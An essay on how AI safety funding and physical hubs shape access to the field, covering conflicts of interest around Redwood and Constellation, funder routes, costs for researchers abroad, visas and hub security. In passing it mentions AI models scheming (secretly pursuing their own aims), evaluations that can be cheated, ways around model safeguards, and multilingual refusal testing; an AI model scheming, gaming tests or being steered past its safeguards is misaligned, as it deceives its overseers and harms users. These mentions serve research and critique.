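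The Redwood grant is part of the best-documented case of closeness between a funder and a hub. The anonymous critics who complained about Constellation's culture in March 2023 also reported that Redwood had received just over $21 million. Open Philanthropy had given two grants of $10 million each, they wrote, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn. About $14 million was for Redwood's own work and $7 million for Constellation, which Redwood then ran.

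According to the critics, many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked from Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a different grantmaker there. Open Philanthropy's own record of its June 2023 grant mentions only "some" staff working from Constellation.

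The critics thought poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much funding. They compared Redwood with CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. Redwood had 3.5 times as much, but in their view its research wasn't 3.5 times better. They conceded that a comparison by headcount was more favourable to Redwood, since only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on risks to humanity's survival.

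The critique didn't identify which grantmakers had worked on the Redwood grants, or whether any of the relationships overlapped with a funding decision. One reader called the ties "incredibly problematic" and asked about both points. If the grantmakers with personal ties had no part in the decisions, the case looks much weaker, although their colleagues might still have gone easy on a friend's partner.

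The board seat is easier to defend than the personal ties. Another commenter pointed out that funders often sit on the boards of organisations they fund, and that after FTX collapsed people blamed its investors for not taking board seats. A director can see the accounts and ask awkward questions. But directors owe loyalty to the organisation, and this one also helped to run its largest funder.

### Whether a close funder makes publishing unnecessary

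The critics also argued that Redwood had less reason to publish because it was close to its main funder. Research organisations publish partly so that funders who don't know them can judge their work. Redwood's main funder already had access to its plans and current thinking through its board, its staff and a shared office. Redwood could therefore leave much of its research unpublished without risking its income. By the critics' count, conferences had accepted only two of its papers.

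If the critics were right that Redwood wrote up too little of its work, this mostly hurt other people. Another funder would have had to rely largely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. Outside specialists couldn't point out mistakes, and an academic competing for the same money couldn't show that her results were better. The critics estimated that writing up a project takes only 10 to 20% of the time spent on it, so they thought Redwood could easily have written up more.

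The critics acknowledged that Redwood had other reasons for not publishing. It meant much of the research to guide its own next steps, and some of its leaders apparently worried about adding unreliable papers to the field. A more distant funder might not have changed its publishing habits much. Seeing unpublished work should also help a funder make better decisions. Some of the critics had seen Redwood's unpublished work and thought it was generally worse than the published papers. If they were right, a close funder had more reason than an outsider to be sceptical of Redwood.

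### The replies

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, replied that the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad early on. After a project fails, it's easy to give a convincing explanation of why it was bound to fail. He also rated Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, on a par with research scientists at a top university for machine learning. Some of the critics changed their view of Shlegeris after reading this, so a trusted reference influenced even people who were complaining about insiders.

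Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, doubted that Redwood's funding had left less money for other groups. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend but lacked people with the time and knowledge to judge proposals, and it wouldn't have given much more to other groups if Redwood hadn't existed. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had also used up grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees because of the board connection. He was also disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and he suspected a bias against academia.

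A grantmaker who had recently taken on much of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work then explained what had happened with the list of those academics that Steinhardt had sent in November and December. At the time, the grantmaker was working full-time on applications from people who had lost funding in the FTX collapse. That work tailed off in January, but bigger grants and other projects followed. The grantmaker hadn't decided against anyone on the list and planned to talk to several in the next quarter, but admitted that it would have been right to contact at least a few by about February.

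This answers the charge of bias reasonably well. The urgent applications had come through a form, so the grantmaker hadn't neglected the academics to help friends from the office, although FTX's former grantees already had ties to the field. But it also means that the delay had nothing to do with merit. People recommended by a respected adviser waited for months because nobody had time to write to them, and an equally good academic whom Steinhardt had never met wasn't on the list. Neither had received a rejection they could appeal. Someone who ate lunch in the same building as the grantmaker could at least have asked about funding in person.

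### How people can get money in 2026

Grantmakers are still short of time, and there is far more money to give. Coefficient expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, and the former grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate AI safety grants worldwide. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million this year with roughly one full-time staff member, or about $20,000 per hour of that person's work.

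Even well-known organisations can have trouble getting funders' attention. The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes recommends grants for SFF, asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient was short of grantmakers when groups such as METR and MATS could each usefully spend another $10 million. Muehlhauser didn't discuss particular groups, but said his staff had no time to reach some good organisations in the queue. Others had found new uses for money since their last grant, and Coefficient couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months. Some wanted other funders, or had plans that were good but not good enough.

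Coefficient Giving has tried to reach people it doesn't know. In 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million in five months through Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited applications even from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics. Its technical safety team made over $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a fellowship with the team. If the team spent what it planned, roughly a quarter of that money went through the open call. Coefficient also ran an open call for AI governance, which began with a short form, and said it might pass strong applications to more than 20 other donors. An applicant could therefore use one form to reach donors who would otherwise be very hard to meet.

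Muehlhauser's team has since closed a call for applications to free up staff for finding founders and starting new organisations. He says this work takes far more staff time per dollar but fills gaps for which nobody had sent a good application. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advert, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, also describes the funder's grantmaking as "increasingly proactive". This approach may well be the best use of the money, but it makes being known to the staff more important.

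Coefficient still has open calls for training programmes, events and coworking spaces. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites would-be founders to put themselves forward. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the following estimates, as of 1 November, of this year's giving across the field.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | How to get money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Staff find most grantees; some open calls |
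| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No way to apply for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Staff find grantees; occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Staff find most grantees; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences | $60 million together | No general applications |
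| SFF | $64 million | Applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Applications |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | $33 million together | Applications |

Funders that take general applications account for $142 million of about $1.85 billion, or 8%. The share of money that people can apply for is higher, because Coefficient also runs open calls. If those made up a quarter of its giving, as they may have for technical research in 2025, the share would be about 21%. These figures are rough because some of the money appears twice, Coefficient's billion seems to include work on biological risks, and no funder in the table seems to publish a breakdown by route. Still, most of the money seems to go to people whom a funder's staff approached or already knew.

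Regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to hand out as they see fit, is a small part of the field's funding. On Manifund, regrantors make their own decisions and everything is public, according to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. SFF has about 40 "Speculators" with $400,000 to $500,000 each. Even if Manifund's regrantors and SFF's Speculators spent their entire budgets this year, the total would be less than 2% of the field's funding.

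The Speculators matter more than that suggests, because a grant from one of them guarantees an applicant a place in SFF's main funding round. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had a Speculator grant. Anyone can apply to SFF, but in practice an applicant needs to convince one of about 40 people. That's much better for a stranger than having to convince one particular person, provided the 40 don't all know the same people.

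### Where grantmakers work, and their conflict rules

Coefficient's staff may no longer have regular desks at Constellation. Coefficient Giving (2026) lists its own offices in San Francisco and Washington and coworking spaces in New York and London when describing its working arrangements, but doesn't mention Constellation. About 12 people use the San Francisco office on a typical day. Staff could still visit Constellation or have a few desks elsewhere, and a manager at Constellation says on its recruitment page that Constellation's staff work with leading organisations in grantmaking and research.

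The funder still values being near its grantees. It pays staff 10% extra if they regularly work from the San Francisco or Washington office, and it favours in-person work partly because relationships are easier to build in the same city.

Some people who run hubs now also help distribute money. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that owns Lighthaven, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 and is one of its 15 evaluators. FAR.AI, which runs FAR.Labs, is on a panel of nine organisations that advises SFF on disputed grants, although SFF says the panel can't approve or veto anything. Austin Chen, who raises money for Mox, founded Manifund. None of this shows that members of those hubs get favours. But the critics in 2023 were worried about a different arrangement, in which a funder's staff sat in somebody else's hub. A conflict policy written for a funder's employees doesn't obviously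 cover hub managers who give out money.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has fairly strict rules on paper. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone investigating grants to keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and other ties that might matter, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. It may tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, ask someone independent to review the grant, or remove the grantmaker from the investigation. Coefficient also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, and suggests they attend as observers instead.

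This would now flag most of the ties the critics described, although the public summary doesn't include how often anyone steps aside. The remedy also depends partly on finding another suitable reviewer, which is probably hard in a field with so few grantmakers. An acquaintance from lunch probably wouldn't count as a close friend, and it would be unreasonable to expect people to list everyone they had eaten with.

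Manifund's bulletin reports that Coefficient has given Redwood more than $70 million over two years, over three times the total that critics counted in 2023. Redwood may have earned this with better research, and much more money is available now. But although Coefficient mentioned the grant in a September post, it hadn't added it to its public database by November, so an outsider using the database to compare grantees would have missed one of the largest.

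### What studies of science funding found

Research on grant review elsewhere gives some idea of whether such rules work. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold's *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997) examined the scores reviewers gave 114 applicants for Swedish Medical Research Council fellowships. Applicants with ties to a member of the reviewing committee got higher competence scores than applicants of the same sex with equally good publications but no ties. An applicant without ties would have needed roughly three more papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference.

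The council already barred reviewers from scoring people they were associated with. The advantage came from the other committee members, who gave higher scores to their colleagues' associates. Taking a grantmaker off a case might therefore achieve less than it seems to if the colleague who takes over knows that the applicant is the grantmaker's friend.

This was a single round in one country in 1995, and few of the applicants had ties. The reviewers may also have known of strengths in those applicants that a publication count missed. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li tried to separate this knowledge from bias, using almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. She then compared the committees' decisions with how often other scientists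 cited the resulting research, including research from applications the committees had rejected.

Li found that reviewers favoured work related to their own, even when it was no better than other work. They were also better at telling good related projects from bad ones. The second effect was slightly larger, so replacing them with impartial reviewers who knew less would probably have made the funded research a little worse.

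An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a grantmaker can fund two of five projects. Three belong to people she eats lunch with and are worth 9, 6 and 3 out of 10. The other two belong to strangers and are worth 8 and 5. She understands her friends' projects well but adds a point to each because she likes them, so she rates them 10, 7 and 4. She can't tell the strangers' projects apart and rates both 6.5.

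| The grantmaker | Projects she funds | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nobody and picks at random | Any two | 6.2 |
| Knows her friends' work and favours them | 9 and 6 | 7.5 |
| Knows her friends' work but doesn't favour them | 9, and either 8 or 5 | 7.75 |
| Knows everyone's work and favours nobody | 9 and 8 | 8.5 |

The friends' projects are slightly worse on average than the strangers', but the biased grantmaker still does better than the ignorant one because she knows which friend to turn down. The stranger with the excellent project has no chance of a grant from her, but would have had a 40% chance with someone who picked at random. Removing her bias would raise that stranger's chance to 50%. The stranger would be sure of a grant only if the grantmaker found out how good the project is.

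This complicates the criticism of funders who work in hubs. Over lunch, grantmakers grow fond of people, but they also learn which projects are going badly. Moving them to a separate office might make funding fairer but less well informed. Strangers would gain more if grantmakers used some of that lunch time to get to know work by people outside the hubs. Papers are one of the few ways a distant grantmaker can learn what a stranger can do, which gives some support to the critics' argument about publishing.

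Li's result doesn't justify everything the critics objected to. The ties she measured were between people who worked on similar subjects, and the National Institutes of Health already barred close collaborators and colleagues from judging each other. A personal tie, such as marriage to a grantee's director, doesn't make someone a better judge of machine learning. The reviewers she studied also sat on committees, so one enthusiastic reviewer couldn't decide an application alone, whereas an AI safety grant may depend on one person's recommendation.

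Funders that use several evaluators in a round, such as Lightcone Commons and SFF, could measure the bias directly. They could ask evaluators to record which applicants they know, then compare the ratings that acquaintances and strangers give the same project. A few years later, they could check whose ratings better predicted how the projects turned out.

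## Newcomers outside the Bay Area and London

A software engineer in Nairobi who wants to work on AI safety faces the same obstacles as an outsider in Berkeley, but she also has to pay for a flight, get a visa and perhaps leave a job or young children for several months. She is also less likely to know anyone who can recommend her. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, so most cities probably have nobody whose recommendation an AI safety employer would recognise.

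How useful video calls are depends partly on a newcomer's time zone. A talk at 12:30 pm on a December afternoon in Berkeley starts at 5:30 pm in São Paulo, 9:30 pm in Lagos, 11:30 pm in Nairobi and 3:30 the next morning in Jakarta. Lagos and Nairobi are within three hours of London, so a researcher in Africa who wants regular calls with a mentor would do better to find one in London.

### Where the jobs and programmes are

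The only count of AI safety jobs by city seems to come from *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a forum discussion from May 2024 or earlier. A commenter searched the 80,000 Hours job board and found 112 roles. San Francisco had 61 and London had 16, and the other 35 were remote or elsewhere.

Newer figures cover employers instead of cities. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed adverts from the same board over the three years to March 2026. Six AI companies posted 645 of them, including 253 from Anthropic. Public institutions, mostly in the United States and Britain, posted 386, including 215 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Zurek notes that employers also fill many jobs without advertising, and those are presumably the hardest to hear about from another continent.

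Some employers are more flexible about experience than about location. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* doesn't require earlier work on safety, but the person hired must come to the San Francisco office three days a week, and OpenAI helps with relocation. Its charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, was advertising 15 jobs in November 2026, all in San Francisco, according to Manifund.

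There are exceptions. The company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds was advertising three remote jobs, with two to four weeks a year in the Bay Area. Staff at Astralis, another funder, work remotely from Britain, the United States and Sweden.

The main training programmes are in much the same places as the jobs. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists MATS in Berkeley and London, Astra in Berkeley, and LASR Labs and ARENA in London. The ERA fellowship is in Cambridge, about an hour from London by train. LASR Labs has small teams write a research paper in 13 weeks, and ARENA teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work. People can apply from anywhere, but they have to move if they get in.

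### Whether new money will reach other places

One argument from 2026 is that the coming growth in AI safety funding will mostly benefit people who already have funding, because funders who need to spend quickly will turn to established organisations and people they trust. They will miss people in places such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo who draft governance frameworks and teach others about AI, often without a salary or institutional support. The proposed remedy is for funders to judge the work itself and send scouts to find it, as sports clubs do.

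Grantmakers are short of time, and good small projects miss out. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a new public database of funding opportunities, and the team behind the database ran a $1 million grant round that attracted 581 applications. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. But that shows a general shortage, and Bay Area applicants could have been among those who missed out.

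There is less evidence on geography. *Voice and Access in AI*, by Adan, Trager and colleagues, describes Africa, Latin America and much of Asia as largely excluded from developing and governing AI. But it covers AI in general, so it doesn't show that AI safety funders have overlooked anyone in those regions. Nobody seems to have counted the good candidates in cities such as Lagos or Jakarta whom funders rejected or never heard from.

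A large British grant programme comes closest to providing such a count. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Part of that steep drop could be chance. About 7.5% of applications succeeded. If every application had that chance, a country that sent three would have about a 21% chance of winning anything, and even one that sent ten would miss out nearly half the time. It isn't possible to tell whether the reviewers favoured some countries without the number of applications from each, which the announcements don't give. A second round might have helped, but UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to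 run a similar programme in 2026.

The claim that new money will follow old paths is a prediction, and what has happened so far in 2026 points both ways. Manifund lists several developments that support it:

- Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train AI models, has a $5 million safety fund that accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain.
- The Foresight Institute strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.
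- BlueDot Impact moved its headquarters to San Francisco and is building a campus there for more than 200 people.

BlueDot had made 1,276 small grants by November, nearly all of them this year. A new Berlin fund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, with no geographic focus. Astralis funds work in Asia and Europe, including a hub in Singapore.

The largest sums still come from a few countries. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which adds up published grants, finds that two British agencies have provided $233 million, compared with $36.5 million from Canada and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia. Some of that money went abroad. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total support for building up the field in that region at roughly $800,000, about 0.2% of Manifund's estimate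 of what Coefficient gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025 alone. Latin America has few AI safety researchers to fund, partly because so few people there have been paid to enter the field.

### What the fellowships pay for

Constellation's visiting fellowship covers travel, housing and meals, which removes most of the cost of coming to Berkeley. Fellows choose their own hours and have no compulsory activities. They can also arrive late or leave early if they are there for most of the programme. But they can't take part remotely, because Constellation considers meeting people in person one of the main benefits.

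Constellation's Astra fellowship suits people who would have to give up a salary, because its monthly stipend totals $42,000 over five months. According to cleverhack, applicants don't need experience in AI safety. MATS pays $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over its 12 weeks, and provides free housing in Berkeley. LASR Labs pays £15,000 and provides food, an office and help with travel.

The hypothetical budget below shows how much difference this makes. A researcher earns $3,000 a month at home, where her rent is $500, and wants to spend three months in Berkeley. The desk price is for the cheapest shared desk at Mox, across the bay in San Francisco, and the stipend is Astra's. The other prices are assumptions, and the calculations exclude tax.

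| Three months | Paying her own way | Visiting fellow | Astra fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Visa costs | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Room | $5,400 | $0 | $5,400 |
| Food and other living costs | $3,000 | $900 | $3,000 |
| Desk | $1,350 | $0 | $0 |
| Rent at home | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Lost pay | $9,000 | $0 to $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Stipend | $0 | $0 | −$25,200 |
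| **Net cost** | **$21,850** | **$2,800 to $11,800** | **−$4,700** |

If she pays her own way, the trip costs more than seven months of her salary. As a visiting fellow she loses very little if her employer or a grant keeps paying her, which is the situation Constellation has in mind. If her pay stops, the free flights and room cover less than half of what the trip would otherwise cost her. As an Astra fellow she would come out ahead, even on the pessimistic assumption that she has to pay for her own flights, meals and room.

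The result depends a lot on rent. If rent rose by $500 a month, a three-month stay would cost $1,500 more for someone paying her own way and no more for a visiting fellow. Whether a hub's staff choose a newcomer therefore matters more as Berkeley gets more expensive.

A shorter visit is much cheaper. At the same prices, a month as a free visitor at FAR.Labs would cost about $4,900, plus any lost pay. BlueDot's Rapid Grants could cover that. They go up to $20,000 and can pay for travel, and BlueDot decides in five days on average, according to Manifund. Grants so far average about $7,200. In an earlier post, *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, BlueDot Impact invited applications from its own community, which included anyone taking one of its courses. That community is easier to join than most in AI safety.

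### Who still can't come

Some people can't get a visa, even if someone else pays for their flight. The United States lets citizens of about 40 countries visit for up to 90 days without one, but Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil aren't among them. Germans can visit without a visa, but the shortest visiting fellowship would use up their 90 days. Britain generally lets visitors stay for up to six months, though Nigerians, Kenyans and Indonesians need a visa first. Neither country normally lets visitors do paid work, so a programme that pays people usually has to find another immigration route for them.

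Programmes differ in how much they help with visas. Constellation gives visiting fellows guidance. MATS sponsors J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors with an approved sponsor, while ERA and ARENA cover visa costs, according to cleverhack. A sponsor can do little when a government restricts visas. In December 2025 the United States announced that it would suspend visitor, student and exchange visas for most Nigerians from January 2026.

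Family is the other big obstacle. Constellation's offer of housing doesn't mention partners or children, and a parent who shares childcare can't easily leave home for three months, let alone Astra's five. A lawyer in Jakarta who has two children and doesn't yet work on AI safety couldn't be a visiting fellow and would have to apply to a program like Astra, which requires the longer absence.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes trying to enter the field without a fellowship. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project while volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and going to events. By June, Marais had had some promising conversations but had no paid contract. In the discussion that followed, Marais asked for more openings that don't require people to move for months.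 Karen Maria Alston, who was making a similar transition, wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income.

The new MATS Residency requires less time away from home. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and lasts six months to two years, only a third of which residents need to spend in an office. Someone on a six-month residency could spend two months in London and four at home. But MATS takes at most 30 residents a year, and they must be able to run their own research with little supervision, so the residency won't help many beginners.

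### What people can do from home

Remote programmes are easier to get into. cleverhack cites estimates that part-time remote programmes accept close to 20% of applicants, compared with 3% to 10% for selective full-time ones. The applicants probably differ, so the same person's chances wouldn't necessarily double. A remote mentor can see someone's work every week and recommend them afterwards, which is most of what an employer wants from a reference, but can't introduce them to people who happen to be working nearby.

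People can also study alone. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so an engineer in Lagos can work through the same exercises as someone in the London classroom. She should learn much the same skills, but nobody will have seen her do the exercises.

Weekend research sprints reach far more people than any hub does. Apart Research, which runs sprints that anyone can join, reports on its *About* page that they have had more than 8,700 participants and produced 1,700 projects. People of over 120 nationalities have taken part in its programmes. A weekend is long enough to test an idea and meet a few collaborators, and Apart takes some promising projects further through a fellowship. Just over 100 researchers have been fellows, or about one for every 87 sprint participants, though some people have probably joined several sprints. Apart also counts more than 60 publications, some of which may be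 its own staff's work. It doesn't report how many participants found jobs.

Conferences are better for meeting people. Zurek began the study of job adverts after finding that much of what field-builders know about hiring exists only in unpublished documents or in conversations at Effective Altruism Global conferences. Marais went to the London one and got encouragement and advice. A conference takes a few days, and in the Harvard experiment 90 minutes in the same room was enough to start some collaborations. If distance matters less once people know each other, as Clancy argues, a conference followed by months of video calls might give a newcomer a good part of what a fellowship would, though she would still need a visa.

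Hubs in other cities let newcomers meet regularly with others in the field without flying to the Bay Area or London. The best-documented hub is in Buenos Aires. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes a community there of a couple of hundred people around the city's main university. Members take courses together, meet weekly to reproduce recent safety papers in code, and can apply for a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. They have also published research, including work on monitoring AI models' written reasoning, some of it with established researchers abroad.

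Latin America's AI safety community has produced much more than one would expect from its budget, but it has few senior researchers and no permanent institution. Much of its research begins in weekend sprints, and the projects don't build on each other as they would in a laboratory. The region's two best-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico City, have both closed. The community also depends on a few foreign donors, so FTX's collapse led to cancelled outreach across the region.

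Successful members also tend to leave, or at least to take jobs with organisations elsewhere. Eitán Sprejer, who co-founded the Buenos Aires hub, now leads the fellowship at Apart Research. This is evidence that people can enter the field from Argentina, but if most of a city's experienced people work for foreign organisations, newcomers there still have few local employers to apply to.

Other regional efforts are newer or have published less about their results. The Global Center on AI Governance lists an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security among its projects, and Foresight has added a community group in Cape Town.

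### Whether distance protects independent thinking

Living far away may have one advantage, which is that people are less likely to absorb the hubs' opinions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that when funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings, they can mistake agreement for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it was criticising a world it belongs to.)

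The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream research and reinvent existing methods. The article also cites researchers who think studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, risk repeating the mistakes of 1970s researchers who thought they had taught apes language. Many of the scheming papers come from a small, close-knit group who already expected to find such behaviour.

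These are reasonable worries, but the article doesn't compare people inside the hubs with people outside them. A researcher in Lagos who reads the same forums every day might share all of Berkeley's assumptions. Some researchers in Buenos Aires study subjects that would be familiar at Constellation, perhaps because they hope to work with people there or apply to the same funders. Oliver Habryka's remark that many people think better away from Berkeley was about people who had already spent time and made contacts there.

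A Brazilian project better illustrates the advantages of working far from the hubs. Researchers connected with the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of harmful requests in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that whether a model refused could depend heavily on which group the request targeted. Testing this properly takes people who know Portuguese and the insults and stereotypes Brazilians use, and far more of them live in Goiás than in Berkeley. Safety training also tends to work less well in languages with little training data, so similar gaps probably exist in many other countries. Local researchers are well placed to find them.

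Independent work is useful only if people who can act on it hear about it. A researcher in Goiás who discovers that a model is easy to misuse in Portuguese needs somebody at the company to read her email, which is easier to arrange if they have met. She might keep her independence and still meet such people by living at home and visiting a hub for a few weeks at a time, which is also the cheapest way to use one.

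## Security, trust and focus: the case for closed doors

A visitor who can afford a few weeks in Berkeley still needs a hub's staff to let her in, and organisers have serious reasons to turn some people away. They want to protect people and information, let staff of rival organisations talk frankly, and keep the building from getting too crowded to be useful. These reasons all justify some restriction, but not all of them justify choosing people by reputation.

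### Security

A hub has more to protect than an ordinary coworking office. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may want to tell the developer before anyone else hears about it. Another may have a striking result that turns out to be a bug, which is hard to take back once a guest has posted it online. Staff from AI companies know things that competitors would pay a lot for. A few people also now want to hurt those who work on AI.

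That last danger has become much more serious since late 2025. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside after an apparent threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, an activist group. According to an internal message, he had been on site before. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the suspect was carrying a text calling for the murder of people who run or invest in AI companies, along with a list of names and addresses. He denies the charges.

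Lin also reports that a man followed an employee with a badge into Anthropic's lobby the same month and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. Lin describes a second incident that month, in which someone who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened employees' children online. Anthropic also disclosed "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means" in its filing for a stock market listing. It spent $2.75 million protecting its chief executive in 2025, about twice what the Lightcone Offices cost to run for a year, so hubs can't afford protection on that scale.

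All these incidents involved companies. None of the five hubs seems to have reported an attack or a theft of information in 2025 or 2026, though they might have good reasons to keep such incidents quiet. People from the threatened companies also spend time in the hubs' buildings, so it would be unwise to wait for an attack before restricting entry.

Constellation has published more about its security staff than about its security rules. Its job advert *Director of Site Services* mentions a Security & Safety Lead and asks for someone to set standards for a "high-trust, high-traffic environment". Another advert, *IT Lead*, covers guest sign-in kiosks, access control, security audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into systems to find weaknesses. Constellation doesn't seem to have published a policy on visitors or confidentiality, so an outsider can't tell what a guest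 has to sign or which rooms are off limits. The smaller hubs also seem to have said little publicly about security.

Selective admission is a weak way to protect company secrets, because the people who would gain most from learning them are often inside already. The speakers Dunn and colleagues invited to Constellation included staff from five competing AI companies. An OpenAI secret is probably more useful to Anthropic than to a graduate student from Lagos, so company staff at a hub have to watch what they say whether or not the hub admits the student.

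A hub's size also makes secrets hard to keep. Suppose each person in a building has a 1% chance per year of passing on something confidential that they overheard, through malice or carelessness, independently of everyone else. With 250 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. If stricter admission halved each person's risk, the chance would still be 71%. If the researchers instead had the conversation in a locked room with ten people in it, chosen no more carefully than the rest, the chance would be about 10%. The 1% is invented, but for any small risk per person, cutting the number of listeners from 250 to ten helps far more than making the listeners twice as reliable.

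Locked rooms would therefore provide most of the protection that unpublished results and company information need, and hubs with private offices already have them. The rooms add to the rent, and people have to remember to close the doors. Work that needs real secrecy, such as anything involving a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), shouldn't be done in a shared building.

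Escorted visits are less useful, because escorting a guest for a day takes a day of somebody's time and people talk less freely around an escorted guest. Escorts suit tours and single meetings. For longer visits, a hub could let guests use the kitchen and common areas during the day but not the offices. Visiting fellows at Constellation get access at all hours, according to the fellowship listing *Visiting Fellow*, and it's reasonable to require more checks for that than for daytime use of the common areas.

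Personal safety depends more on the entrance than on the admissions process. The man in Anthropic's lobby walked in behind an employee, so a door that lets in one person at a time would probably have stopped him. Checking identity documents would help catch people who use false names. Dunn and colleagues showed the exact address of their event only to people who registered, an easy precaution that still allowed strangers to ask for a place.

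A hub should refuse anyone who has made threats, but it can do that without requiring a well-known researcher to vouch for everyone else. Hubs look for concern about AI risk, but that concern doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the man charged over the attack on Altman's home had written online about existential risk from AI.

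### Trust between rivals

Trust is a better argument for selection than security. Constellation says that, unlike a conference, a workspace that operates continuously gives relationships time to develop, which builds trust. An Anthropic researcher is more likely to tell someone at METR that one of its tests is easy to cheat on, or admit to doubts about her own company's safety plan, if she trusts him to be discreet. He has a good reason to be discreet if they will be eating lunch together next week.

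Published papers can't always replace these conversations. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If other companies do the same, outsiders may learn about some safety problems only because someone mentions them in private.

Constellation argues that continuous contact builds trust. This is a good reason to have a fairly stable group of people who see each other often, but less clearly a reason to admit only people the group already trusts. If Constellation is right, newcomers can earn trust after they arrive. It already takes in many fellows and short-term visitors every year and still describes itself as high-trust.

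Hubs could also borrow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who else was there. It is free to adopt, and speakers don't have to know everyone present. It works less well in a small field, where listeners can often guess who said something from its content. It also needs a penalty for people who break it, and the obvious one is losing access.

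Any hub needs the power to remove people who lie or harass others. The most extreme case near the Berkeley hubs involves Jack LaSota, who used to attend rationalist meetups there. LaSota unsettled people so much that one organisation banned her from its official events. She later led a splinter group linked to six deaths, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out*. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, has since increased security and raised standards of behaviour at its events.

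The organisers who banned LaSota seem to have judged well, but they had seen how she behaved. It's much harder to predict who will cause harm before they arrive, because such people are rare. Suppose five of every 1,000 applicants would go on to harass someone. A hub asks around about all of them and identifies four of the five, but also hears unfounded doubts about 5% of the rest. If the hub rejects everyone it has doubts about, it turns away about 54 people, 50 of whom would not have harassed anyone.

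A hub might accept these mistakes, since harassment does a lot of damage and other good people want the desks. But the mistakes won't fall evenly, because people are more likely to have vague doubts about someone awkward or unfamiliar than about a friend of a friend. The hub would still admit the fifth harasser, so it needs a good way of removing people however carefully it selects them.

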